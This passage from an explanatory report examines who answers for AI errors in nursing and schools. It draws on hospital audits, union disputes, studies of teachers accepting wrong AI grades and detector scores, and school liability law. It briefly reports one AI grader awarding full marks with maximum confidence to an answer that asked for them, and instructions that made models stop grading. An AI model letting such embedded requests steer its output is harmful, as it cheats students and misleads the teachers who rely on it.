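Boards could investigate nurses in senior management, though they are unlikely to. ANA's code applies to "nurses in all roles", and many of the executives who choose and configure ward software are licensed nurses. A chief nursing officer who switched on an alert system without testing it arguably made a nursing practice decision. But a complaint is more likely to concern the person whose name is on the chart.

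### Oregon's law on the title of nurse

Oregon's House Bill 2748, which the state legislature passed in 2025, bars any nonhuman entity, including an AI-powered agent, from using nursing titles such as registered nurse and nurse practitioner. A patient who hears a program call itself a nurse would reasonably assume that, like a human nurse, it can lose its licence and must answer to a nursing board.

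Oregon's law bars software from claiming to be a nurse, but hospitals there can still use it to phone patients and ask about their medicines. Scientific American reports that Mount Sinai advertised its phone agent, Sofiya, with life-size cutouts of a woman in scrubs. Oregon's law does not apply in New York, where Mount Sinai is, and a rule about titles probably would not have stopped the cutouts even in Oregon. The law protects patients from one kind of deception, but it does not protect the nurse who must sign off on the calls.

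### One hospital's written procedure

A hospital can set much more exact rules than a professional body. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, studied a 1,050-bed emergency hospital in western Romania. Since September 2024, the hospital's software has continuously scored adult inpatients for signs of deterioration and sent alerts to the nurses' station. The software does not prescribe treatment.

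The hospital decided in advance who must respond to alerts. On the 16 wards in the study, 138 of 311 nurses held an alert-response role, most of them shift coordinators and senior nurses. Everyone else could see the alerts but did not document the response. This makes the responsibility clear to the whole ward, but the bedside nurse may be the one who knows that a patient's pulse is fast because he has just walked to the toilet.

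Nurses in the role had five duties. Auditors checked ten randomly chosen alerts for each of 87 nurses, from December 2025 to February 2026.

| Duty | Nurses for whom it came up | Nurses who met it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Record that a person verified the output before acting on it | 87 | 74 (85%) |
| Record the tool's identifier and software version | 87 | 66 (76%) |
| If the alert changed the care plan, note that the patient or a proxy knows AI contributed | 79 | 62 (78%) |
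| Report implausible alerts as incidents | 61 | 38 (62%) |
| Keep patient data out of unapproved AI tools | 87 | 81 (93%) |

Only 44 of the 87 nurses met every duty that applied on all ten of their alerts. This count makes practice look worse than it was, because a single slip was enough to fail a nurse. Across all 870 alerts, nurses met every duty that applied 76 percent of the time. But most of the nurses who fell short failed on more than one alert. The auditors automatically failed all ten alerts of the six nurses who had put patient data into an unapproved tool. The other 37 met all their duties on only about 60 percent of their alerts.

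Reporting implausible alerts is probably the duty that matters most to future patients, because it tells people who could fix the software what the nurse knows. It was also the one nurses neglected most often. The auditors counted an alert as implausible if all recorded vital signs were normal or the nurse's note described it as inconsistent with the patient's condition. They found 148 such alerts, about one in six.

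One reason for the gaps is that many nurses did not know the rules. Only 49 of the 87 knew about the procedure. Of the nurses who had taken a course on AI rules, 70 percent met all the duties, compared with 36 percent of the others. That difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, and what remained could be due to chance. Scores on a test of AI law were much more strongly associated with good records, but this is less impressive because the test partly covered the same rules that the auditors checked.

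Tănase and colleagues found no sign that busier nurses did worse. They knew the number of patients per shift but not how busy a nurse was when each alert arrived. The result is surprising because workarounds in the Dutch barcode study were far more common on shifts with more patients.

The hospital treated failures as a training matter. All six transfers of patient data breached privacy law, and the hospital reported two of them to the national data protection authority, but it disciplined none of the nurses. Staff who fall short get a two-hour refresher and then review their own records with a colleague the ward chose as its AI champion. Staff who expect that response have less reason to hide a mistake.

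The auditors checked what nurses wrote, so a nurse could pass by recording that she had verified an alert she only glanced at. A nurse who examined the patient carefully but forgot to record the software version would fail. The study did not measure how accurate the alerts were, so a ward with perfect records could still have been acting on inaccurate alerts.

Romanian law already gives each of these nurses a personal duty of care and documentation, which an algorithm's recommendation does not displace. The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will require hospitals to assign the oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, authority and support. For AI in medical devices, the EU has postponed those duties from August 2027 to August 2028. The hospital deserves some credit for writing a procedure early. But during the study, its only duty under the Act was to ensure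 that staff understood AI, so the Act did not yet require it to give nurses authority to match their responsibility.

### How nurses get a say, or lose it

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes ANA, worries that companies develop clinical tools and hospitals govern them without involving nurses, who then receive the tools as a solution to a problem they may not have. He told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that some AI companies employ doctors but no nurses. When a hospital redesigns emergency triage, he would include a nurse specializing in clinical software, who can explain how an alert moves through the record system, and a triage nurse, who knows what happens when the alert interrupts her assessment of a patient.

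At some hospitals, nurses have a say in AI tools because someone in charge chose to give them one. Scientific American reports that Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, staffed his team with doctors until the chief nursing officer objected, and now advises asking nurses first. At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts bedsores, and she trains her colleagues to use it.

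A union contract can give nurses the right to a formal discussion with managers about a new device. Melissa Beebe, who represents the California Nurses Association at UC Davis Health, used that right before the hospital tried the BioButton chest sensor. Nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe says the managers had few clear answers. They told nurses the device could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but Beebe says the vital signs it tracked change late in such a stroke. Slurred speech and trouble waking the patient come sooner, and the sensor measured neither.

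Under the contract, the nurses got a meeting but no veto, and the pilot went ahead for about a year. Beebe believes the hospital dropped the sensor because nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did. That is consistent with the hospital's explanation that it saw no clear advantage. If anything, the hospital acted well by testing the device alongside its existing monitors and then dropping it, but it would have avoided a year of vague alerts if it had been able to answer the nurses' questions at the start.

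In the summer of 2026 Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, laid off a dozen nurses who read patients' charts and argued with insurers over coverage. According to The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*, their union, the New York State Nurses Association, says that AI software replaced them and that the layoffs broke a contract the nurses had just won by striking. Montefiore calls the claims "inaccurate and misleading" and says the change concerns a nonclinical paperwork programme.

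Montefiore and the union disagree about whether the work is clerical or nursing. Reading a chart to argue that a patient needs three more days in hospital takes clinical knowledge, but the nurse doing it has no physical contact with the patient. If the union is right, the hospital has removed a nurse's judgement from a decision that affects care, and no licensed nurse is accountable when the software fails to justify the longer stay. Professional rules that hold nurses accountable for AI output offer no protection in that case, because no nurse is involved.

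Staff who oversee AI can also lose their say. Traci Tamiko Eto joined the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in 2023 to help build safeguards around its AI. The Next Web reports that she is suing the clinic, alleging that it demoted and then fired her for raising concerns about an AI assistant that at one point had an error rate of up to 67 percent. Mayo says it is committed to responsible AI, and no court has tested her claims.

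Scheduling software also affects how much checking a nurse can do, because it helps determine who works with her. HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, developed a scheduling tool called Timpani with the data company Palantir and uses it at about 130 sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a summary of a Wired investigation, nurses say the tool schedules too few staff or too few experienced ones. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, described shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior and she put off care for the sickest patients to help them with milder cases. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions.

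HCA could show whether that is true by publishing how often its nursing leaders change a schedule and how long each change takes. If they rarely change one, the software is setting the schedule in practice, but if changes are common, the leaders who left Retzloff with four junior colleagues can be asked why.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes Timpani central to a wider complaint about AI in nursing. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses, listed the AI tools nurses encounter in a typical day, and examined three products in depth, namely a patient-monitoring device, a charting application and Timpani. The report opens with a fictional nurse, based on several real ones, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the schedule and finds no one. By the end of her shift, she has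 dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. They cite a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United and the Scientific American article, which are good evidence of what nurses complain about but weaker evidence of how common these problems are. Guidance does exist and nearly always holds the nurse responsible, but it seems to lack any account of who else is. In Penn Today's *AI in nursing raises questions about safety, ethics, and human care* (2026), Antonia Villarruel, dean of nursing at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly says that many organisations want to adopt AI quickly but may lack clear standards for validation or accountability.

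### What nurses think they answer for

Nurses are less certain than their professional bodies about who answers for errors. *Nurses' Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 interview studies from six countries, covering 234 registered nurses. In six of the studies, nurses were unsure who would be accountable. One oncology nurse asked whether it would be the device manufacturer or the software developer, and did not mention nurses. A neonatal nurse had no such doubt and said, "The AI points me in a direction, but I still make the call."

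The difference may come from the tools. The neonatal nurse described a warning about a baby she could examine, so the decision was clearly hers. The reviewers focused on systems that generate text, images or sound, and some of their accountability concerns were about authorship of research papers, not harm to patients. They also disclose that they use and like such tools in their own nursing work, which might have led them to understate the complaints.

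Nursing students seem to expect blame for AI errors before they start work. For *Nursing Students' Perspectives on Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Clinical Practice and Training*, Rony, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 students in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where hospitals are only beginning to use AI. One found it nerve-wracking that nurses could take the blame for an AI mistake "even when we followed all the guidelines". Another did not know whether to trust the software or double-check everything.

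Fear of legal risk does not appear to make nurses more careful. In the Romanian hospital, nurses who felt at greater legal risk were less likely to meet all five duties, though this could easily be because nurses who know the rules have less to fear.

### Whether accountability should stay with the nurse

Making the nurse accountable gives patients a person to ask for an explanation, one who can't refer them to the software company. It may also protect patients if nurses check more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves, though the Romanian results don't support this.

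The better argument is that nurses who ask to be free of accountability for AI might also give up their authority over the patient. Hart had grounds to refuse the charge nurse because he would have had to answer for giving the fluids. If the hospital's policy had made the software's maker answerable for whatever followed from an alert, the charge nurse could have told him that the decision was not his.

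However, this argument works only where a nurse can refuse, as Hart could with a doctor nearby. A Mount Sinai nurse reads about a phone call after it has ended, and Retzloff could not refuse her shift. Nursing bodies want nurses to have the same discretion over software that they have when they delegate to a person. But these bodies can only hold nurses accountable, because only the hospital can give them that authority.

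Ontario's wording suggests a fairer limit. It makes nurses responsible for "the decisions they make", which is narrower than the ANA's wording, under which they are accountable when technology fails. On that reading, a nurse answers for what she decided with the information and time she had, and the hospital answers for the tool, the threshold, the protocol and the workload. A hospital could try to avoid this limit by having her sign everything, so that every error counts as her decision. A signature should therefore count as a decision only if she could have withheld it without being punished or leaving a patient untreated.

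The Romanian procedure gives nurses five duties, and for each one a hospital could write a matching duty for a named manager. If nurses must verify each alert, the manager must give them time to do it. If they must record the software version, somebody should tell them when it changes and what is different. If they must tell patients that AI contributed, they need a short, accurate explanation to give. If they must report implausible alerts, someone with the power to adjust or suspend the system has to reply. If they must not use unapproved tools, the hospital should find out what they were using them for and approve one that does the job. Auditors could then draw ten cases at random for each manager, as they already do for each nurse.

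## Whether teachers catch errors in AI grading and AI detection

The Romanian hospital's procedure specified which nurses had to respond to an alert and what they had to write down, but teachers often have to work out such rules for themselves. In Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, the education department had issued no guidance on teachers' use of generative AI when Farooq, Khan and Raza interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student between March and October 2026 for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026). One principal said of his institute, "there is no policy; everyone is using it for their own ease."

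### What teachers hand over and what they keep

The table shows how many teachers accepted at least a draft from AI for each task. Several teachers' positions on feedback and report comments were unclear from the interviews.

| Task | Teachers who accepted an AI draft or more (of 13) | What they checked the result against |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson plans | 9 | Syllabus |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 9 | Textbook |
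| Marking quizzes | 6 | Marking scheme or answer key |
| Feedback to pupils | 6 | Marking scheme and their own reading of the work |
| Report comments | 4 | What they knew of the pupil's progress |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 2 | The pupil's circumstances |
| Learning objectives | 0 | Their own goals for the class |

Teachers mostly gave AI the parts of a job that they could check against an outside source, such as a textbook. Farooq and colleagues call this "standard-anchored delegation", though a chatbot cannot accept a task as a classroom assistant can. The pattern is clearest in lesson plans. Nine teachers let AI draft the activities and questions, but none accepted an AI draft of the objectives, which they would use to judge the rest of the plan.

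A teacher's knowledge of a particular pupil is harder to write down. One biology teacher had AI analyse his pupils' marks question by question, but he would not let a forecast based on marks decide the grade of a pupil who had been in hospital. Eleven of the 13 teachers would not use AI to encourage or comfort a pupil. The other two used its wording or suggestions only after thinking through the pupil's situation themselves.

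Four of the five private-school teachers accepted substantial AI help with marking quizzes, but one of the six government-school teachers did. The government-school teachers who refused had answer keys, so they could easily have checked the AI's marks. They refused because they expected pupils to see AI marking as a shortcut or a sign that the teacher did not work hard.

Teachers also need knowledge and time to check AI's work. A computer science teacher had AI write a twelve-question paper and, because he knew the textbook, could see that only three or four questions matched it. Another teacher prepared an unfamiliar topic with AI and failed twice to teach it before going back to the book. A maths teacher with 50 to 70 pupils in a class had missed a month of lessons because of polio campaigns, elections and exam duty. The teacher thought that colleagues returning to a backlog like that would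 stop considering whether AI did any harm.

These are teachers' own accounts, and nobody watched them check. Pakistani exams also follow prescribed textbooks closely, so teachers there have an unusually firm standard. But if teachers hand over marking to AI because an answer key lets them catch mistakes, they should catch a wrong mark when the key is in front of them.

### A wrong mark beside the right answers

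In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested something very close to whether teachers catch errors in AI grading. They showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece one pupil's exercise each, in the teacher's own subject. Each exercise had five answers and came with a list stating whether each answer was correct and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They asked the teachers to enter the mark the work deserved.

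The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers out of five, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, while the others saw only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

The study's "grading fairness gap" is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. When the fair mark was 8, a teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1. The measure ignores direction, so a 9 would also have given a gap of 1.

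When the 5 was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points if it supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 if it supposedly came from an algorithm, which is about 14 percent larger. Adjusting for teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points, or 22 percent, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.50 points. When the 5 was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm, a difference that could easily be chance.

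Comparing the labels alone makes the teachers look better at correcting errors than they were. If nobody had changed the 5, the gap from the fair mark would have been 3 points. About half of that gap remained in the harsh case and about 60 percent in the lenient one, even though the list of right and wrong answers was on the screen. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes equally well under both labels, but most of the error remained under both. Some teachers may have had reasons not to correct the mark fully, such as giving credit for effort. When the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point, the effect of the label stayed much the same.

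After marking, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and whether they understood its reasoning. In the harsh case, perceived ability accounted statistically for about 73 percent of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47 percent. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers trust a strict algorithm more than a strict colleague because strictness looks like competence, and that they let a low mark stand if they think the algorithm is able and answerable for its decisions. When the algorithm was lenient, teachers rated it lower on all five measures, and these lower ratings were associated with firmer correction.

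This explanation is less certain than the main result. Teachers gave the ratings after choosing their marks, so those who left the 5 unchanged may have called the grader competent to justify their choice. The paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI label raised perceived ability. If some teachers did relax because they thought the algorithm was responsible, they were wrong, because they would have to explain the mark to the pupil themselves.

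The label made a clear difference among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It made no detectable difference among older or less confident teachers. Some of the ranges overlap, so the difference between the groups is uncertain, but a head teacher might well choose someone from the first group to lead the school's use of AI. General scepticism does not seem to protect teachers either, since those in the experiment were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

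Each teacher marked one exercise, and no real pupil received the mark. Real marking is usually harder, because nobody supplies a list of which answers are correct, and the teacher may be tired. But a teacher who knows that a pupil usually gets 8 might find a 5 suspicious. Megalokonomou says "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," and the researchers are now developing training, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

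### Whether AI graders are too harsh

The result for harsh marks matters more because several recent comparisons found AI graders harsh. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven current models with teaching assistants on up to 56 real student projects. All seven gave lower marks on average, by between 6 points out of 100 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 48 (GPT-6 Sol). The models had a slightly different marking scheme and no report on whether the students' code ran, which could explain part of the gap. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), five of six models marked too low.

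In a study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, two versions of ChatGPT typically gave higher marks than humans did, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026).

The instructions given to an AI grader can matter as much as the model. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) describes tests on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, each marked by two people. The best AI set-up was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while the two human markers differed by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a strict grader ruined the marks given by 14 of the 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The sentence "never give partial credit" made two of three models stop grading altogether. Whoever writes the instructions, whether the maker, the school or the teacher, should therefore be able to say what they were and how they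 affected the marks.

A teacher also cannot assume that changing an AI's mark improves it. If the best systems agree with human markers more closely than the markers agree with each other, some overrides will replace a fair mark with a worse one. A teacher cannot tell from a single mark whether it came from such a system. A school can check by having teachers mark a few dozen pieces without seeing the AI's marks and then comparing the averages.

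### What a detection score does to a mark

Some universities also use AI detectors, programs that estimate how much of a text a language model wrote. These detectors make mistakes, and some have wrongly flagged non-native speakers' English unusually often. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) examines how a detector's report affects a teacher's opinion of the writing itself.

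Researchers wrote a deliberately middling Chinese essay on the effects of online education and gave it to 214 university teachers, along with a report from an invented AI detector. The report put the essay's AI content at either 7 or 87 percent. For half the teachers at each level, it also marked four ordinary, formulaic sentences in red and suggested reviewing them. Each of the four groups had between 52 and 55 teachers.

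| Report | Mark out of 100 | Logical structure (1 to 7) | Intention to intervene (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 73.3 | 4.49 | 3.40 |
| 7 percent, red sentences | 71.9 | 4.37 | 3.72 |
| 87 percent | 60.6 | 3.53 | 4.89 |
| 87 percent, red sentences | 51.6 | 2.89 | 5.66 |

The high percentage alone lowered the essay's mark by almost 13 points, and the red sentences lowered it by another nine. When the percentage was low, the red sentences made no clear difference to the mark. Teachers said they were more likely to intervene when the percentage was high, and more likely still when there were red sentences as well. Intervening meant asking for a revision, reminding the student about independent writing or the rules on AI, or asking how the student wrote the essay.

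A teacher who believes that a machine wrote an essay has grounds to rate its originality lower and to ask the student about the writing process. But the teachers also marked down the logical structure, even though an argument is equally coherent whoever wrote it. The detector's verdict had affected their judgement of the writing itself, and a student who saw only the mark of 52 would not know that there was an accusation of AI use to answer.

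The experiment does not show how well teachers catch a detector's errors, because they could not find out who had written the essay. No group saw the essay without a report, so some of the gap may come from the 7 percent figure reassuring teachers and raising their marks. Du and colleagues used one essay and two extreme percentages. Only 16 of the teachers had ever used such a tool, and people who have seen a detector accuse the wrong student might be warier.

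### Repairing what the AI told pupils

In both experiments the teacher saw the AI's output before any pupil did. In many classrooms the pupil sees it first, and the teacher must deal with the consequences. Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2026) call this "pedagogical repair" in *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair*. They held eight focus groups with 26 American school teachers between July and November 2025.

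The teachers who had used AI for grading and feedback said the software marked synonyms as wrong, penalised creative answers, or gave pupils feedback that contradicted what the teacher had taught. Pupils came to one teacher confused about whom to believe. The teacher had to read the feedback, tell them which parts to ignore and explain again what counted as good work. "I'm correcting the AI's feedback too," said one teacher, who found this more work than giving feedback without AI.

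When a pupil questions a comment the AI wrote, the pupil expects the teacher to defend or withdraw it, and she has to do so without undermining the tool that the school has told the class to use. The software records none of this work unless she overrides something on the screen. A district that counts the hours saved on marking will probably miss the extra hours spent explaining, as hospitals seem to have missed the work of loading delivery robots.

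Much of the rest of what the teachers told Yin and colleagues was about problems they anticipated. They expected software that predicts which pupils are "at risk" to mistake quiet pupils for disengaged ones, and principals to use its flags to judge the teacher. They also thought a district that had paid for a tool would press them to use it. One said of new pupils, "I want to see who they are before I see what the AI says."

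Some teachers like stepping in when pupils question AI grades. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a pilot in which pupils questioned AI scores, especially when a low grade came with cheerful comments. Their teachers explained or reworded the feedback and saw this as a chance to make it more personal. These teachers had helped design the tools and kept the final say over grades, which may be why they minded stepping in less than the teachers in the focus groups did.

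### Returning marks automatically or approving each one

*I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes a tool that Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built after two days of school trips in 2024 left him with about 450 assignments to mark. The tool compared each assignment with his marking scheme, drafted a grade and a comment, and could send both to the student without his involvement. A student later told Swanson that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo an assignment, but Swanson had never seen the comment.

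The comment was accurate, so a test of the tool's accuracy would not have found anything wrong. Swanson was bothered that the student had received what appeared to be a teacher's judgement when no teacher had made it. In April 2026 he stopped the tool from returning feedback to students automatically. The tool still drafts everything, but he now edits, overrides, rejects or approves each draft in a dashboard before the student sees it.

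Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* recommends the same arrangement for every grade, with records that let people trace a decision afterwards. The tool described in the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* also works this way. Teaching assistants can reject the AI's judgement on each point of the marking scheme or write their own feedback.

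When a teacher approves every mark, students have someone who can explain their marks, but only if the teacher has looked at the work. Swanson says teachers have to check the work against the marking scheme, not just glance at the score and click. Reviewing 450 assignments at one minute each takes seven and a half hours. Ten seconds each would cut that to 75 minutes, but ten seconds is barely long enough to open a student's file.

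*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) has the best record of how teachers review AI feedback before using it. In its logs, 117 teachers reviewed 1,349 pieces of feedback. They accepted 77.8 percent without changing a word, and 57 of the teachers never changed anything. The logs do not record whether the feedback was good, so they cannot show how much of this was rubber-stamping. Each teacher saw about 11 items on average, and if one in 20 needed correcting, many careful teachers would have had nothing to change. A school could check for rubber-stamping by putting a few deliberately wrong drafts in the queue, and a hospital could do the same with nurses' notes.

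Reviewing can also be dull enough to make people careless. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on the assistant's mistakes. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to test the quality of the comments first and used them to update the assistant only once. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more interesting, and the tutors enjoyed sharing examples with each other, but redesigning the screen did not remove their doubts about whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors felt and did not count the errors they caught.

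### Reviewing only the doubtful marks

A school can save more time by having the software send the teacher only the answers it grades with low confidence. The system in *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) marked 35 to 65 percent of short answers by itself, at a level the researchers consider expert, and passed the rest to people.

As with the Shenzhen reception chatbot, nobody checks the mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) covers 1,898 parts of physics exam answers. A teacher who accepted every mark that the AI gave with high confidence and no warning would have accepted 1,724 and looked at 174. Only 87 of the accepted marks, about one in 20, differed from the official human score by more than one point, but the teacher would have had to mark all 1,724 again to find them.

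An AI grader can be confident in a wrong mark. One physics exam system from 2024 scored each paper several times and treated agreement between the scores as a sign that the mark was sound. *What a difference two years make* (2026) explains that if the software misread the handwriting the same way each time, it reached the same wrong mark. Students can also exploit the grader. During the tests in *CHiLLER* (2026), a poorly adapted grader gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that asked for them. Checking with a second AI may not help much. The University of Cambridge reports that when researchers had several models mark psychology essays from three British universities, the models' marks were much closer to each other than to the human marks.

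### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

A teacher can also mark the work before looking at the AI's mark. If she has already written down an 8, the AI's 5 out of 10 cannot have influenced her choice. Du and colleagues recommend the same order for AI detectors, with the teacher judging the essay's quality before opening the report.

She might still change her 8 afterwards. The closest test is Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, which used teaching videos rather than pupils' work. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale, and told the raters only that the assistant could be wrong. The raters also recorded how far they agreed with each AI score. About 77 percent of the time, they agreed less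 with a planted error than with a sound score, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Where the researchers had left the AI's scores unchanged, seeing them reduced the raters' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

The raters could often tell the AI's bad scores from its good ones, though far from always. No other group saw the AI's scores first, so the order may not explain this. Part of the reduction in average error also comes from the study's design, because the researcher who decided the "correct" ratings had read the AI's comments.

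No published experiment seems to have compared automatic return, approval, selective review and marking first by counting the errors that reached pupils. Two registered trials come close. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark with no AI suggestion, with a suggested mark, or with a suggested mark and a short explanation. This would show how much the suggestion itself influences teachers' marks, which the Greek experiment could not. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers a real pupil's work and either no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or an assistant designed to be fair or harsh. Neither registration includes results or a group that marks before seeing the AI's mark. Adding such a group to the Greek design would cost little.

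If the teacher marks everything first, the AI saves her no work except perhaps writing some of the comments. A compromise is to mark a sample. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* describes a version in which the AI builds a scale by comparing pairs of pieces of writing thousands of times, and human judges then make some comparisons of their own. The company can then show where people and the AI disagree, and by how much.

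A teacher with 150 essays could do something similar by marking 15 before opening the AI's dashboard. If the AI marks every essay three points too low, 15 essays are enough to reveal it, and the teacher can correct the instructions or drop the tool. But if it badly misjudges only five of the 150, the sample will miss all five more often than not. Swanson found some such errors only because students came to him. His tool had docked points for work it could not see, usually because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page, and he looked at the work and restored the points. He found that students challenged the AI much more readily than they would have challenged him. They are less likely to report a mark that is too high.

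## Who answers to pupils and parents when a school's AI is wrong

Steven Swanson restored students' points when they showed him that his grading tool had made a mistake. A pupil whose teacher refuses to recheck a grade has fewer options than a patient harmed by a nurse's error, because American courts will almost never make a school pay for a bad lesson or a wrong mark.

### Why American courts refuse claims for poor teaching

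The leading case concerns an 18-year-old known in court as Peter W. After 12 years in San Francisco's public schools, he graduated with the reading ability of a fifth-grader, a child of about ten. He sued the school district, alleging that it had overlooked his reading disabilities, put him in classes where he could not read the books, and moved him up each year anyway. He said he could get only jobs that required little or no reading. In 1976 a California appeals court threw out the case before trial.

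To win, he had to show that the district owed him a duty of care. Writing for the court, Rattigan, in *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified Sch. Dist*, agreed that schools must teach with care in the everyday sense. But he held that they owe pupils no duty that a court can enforce with damages, for four reasons:

1. Educators disagree about how and what to teach, so a court has no accepted standard to hold a teacher to.
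2. Whether a child learns to read also depends on health, emotions, home and other things outside a school's control, so nobody can say with confidence that the teaching caused the failure.
3. Being unable to read is not clearly an "injury" as negligence law uses the word.
4. Schools would face claims from unhappy pupils and parents "in countless numbers", at a cost that they and society could not bear.

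Some of these reasons look weaker when software makes the mistake. If a program gives 5 out of 10 to a test with four right answers out of five, anyone with the answer key can see that the mark is wrong without a theory of teaching. But the pupil would still have to show how the wrong mark harmed her. The fear of countless claims would probably grow, because one faulty program can mismark thousands of pupils' tests in a day. A judge who follows Rattigan would most likely still dismiss the case.

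Peter W. also said that the district had told his mother he was working at or near his grade level. The court rejected his claim for careless misstatement on the same grounds as the rest. His claim for deliberate falsehood failed on the narrower ground that he hadn't alleged that anyone relied on the statement. So parents might have a case if they cancelled a tutor because of AI-written progress reports that the school sent home knowing they were false.

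The bar covers teaching but not physical safety. The California Supreme Court has long held that school districts must take reasonable care in supervising pupils and can be liable for injuries that careless supervision causes. Families can also sue over unsafe buildings and playgrounds. If an AI tutor explains fractions badly, the family probably has no claim, but if a pupil tells the tutor that she wants to hurt herself and no adult finds out, her parents may argue that the school failed to supervise her. In a similar lawsuit that Education Week reported in 2026, the plaintiffs blame a school-issued laptop for the mental health crisis of a 13-year-old who had used it to consult a chatbot.

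English courts are more open to claims about education itself. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held a local council liable after its educational psychologist failed to spot a girl's dyslexia. The judges said that teachers can owe pupils a similar duty, though Lord Nicholls would have limited it to manifest incompetence and specific, identifiable mistakes, so that poor teaching alone would not be grounds to sue. Accepting a faulty AI screening for dyslexia without looking at the child might well be such a mistake. The family would still have to prove what difference an earlier diagnosis would have made, which is hard.

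### What a family can do instead

Most families with a complaint about a school's AI will use one of these procedures.

| What went wrong | What the family can do | Who must answer | What the family can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong class mark | Ask the teacher, then appeal to the head or principal | Teacher, then school | A new mark |
| A wrong score in a state test or public exam | Have the score reviewed, usually through the school | Exam board or state | A new score |
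| A poor plan for a disabled pupil | Ask for a meeting, then mediation or a hearing | School district | A better plan, extra teaching |
| A false accusation of cheating | Appeal under the school's rules, rarely go to court | School | A clean record |
| A serious decision by software alone (EU and UK) | Demand that a person reconsider it | Whoever made the decision | A person's decision |

Families rarely get money this way, and an appeal against a class mark starts with the person who approved it. Federal privacy law in the US gives parents a right to have inaccurate school records corrected, but not to dispute the judgement behind a grade. Parents can insist on a correction if a clerk types a 5 where the teacher awarded an 8, but not if the AI suggested the 5 and the teacher approved it.

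European data protection law generally bars software from making decisions alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, the person affected can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept the right to human review. One homework mark is probably not serious enough to count, though a mark that decides a university place might be. A teacher's approval doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rule. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and the same could be true of an AI mark that a teacher approves without checking.

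Exam rules in England are stricter about the human's part. In 2024 the exams regulator, Ofqual, said that AI may not be the only marker of a pupil's work. Under the exam boards' joint guidance, a teacher who marks coursework with AI must still read all of it and decide the mark, whatever the software suggests, so the teacher remains responsible for the mark.

Disciplinary bodies add little. England's Teaching Regulation Agency, for example, leaves incompetence to employers.

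### The essays that the Massachusetts software misscored

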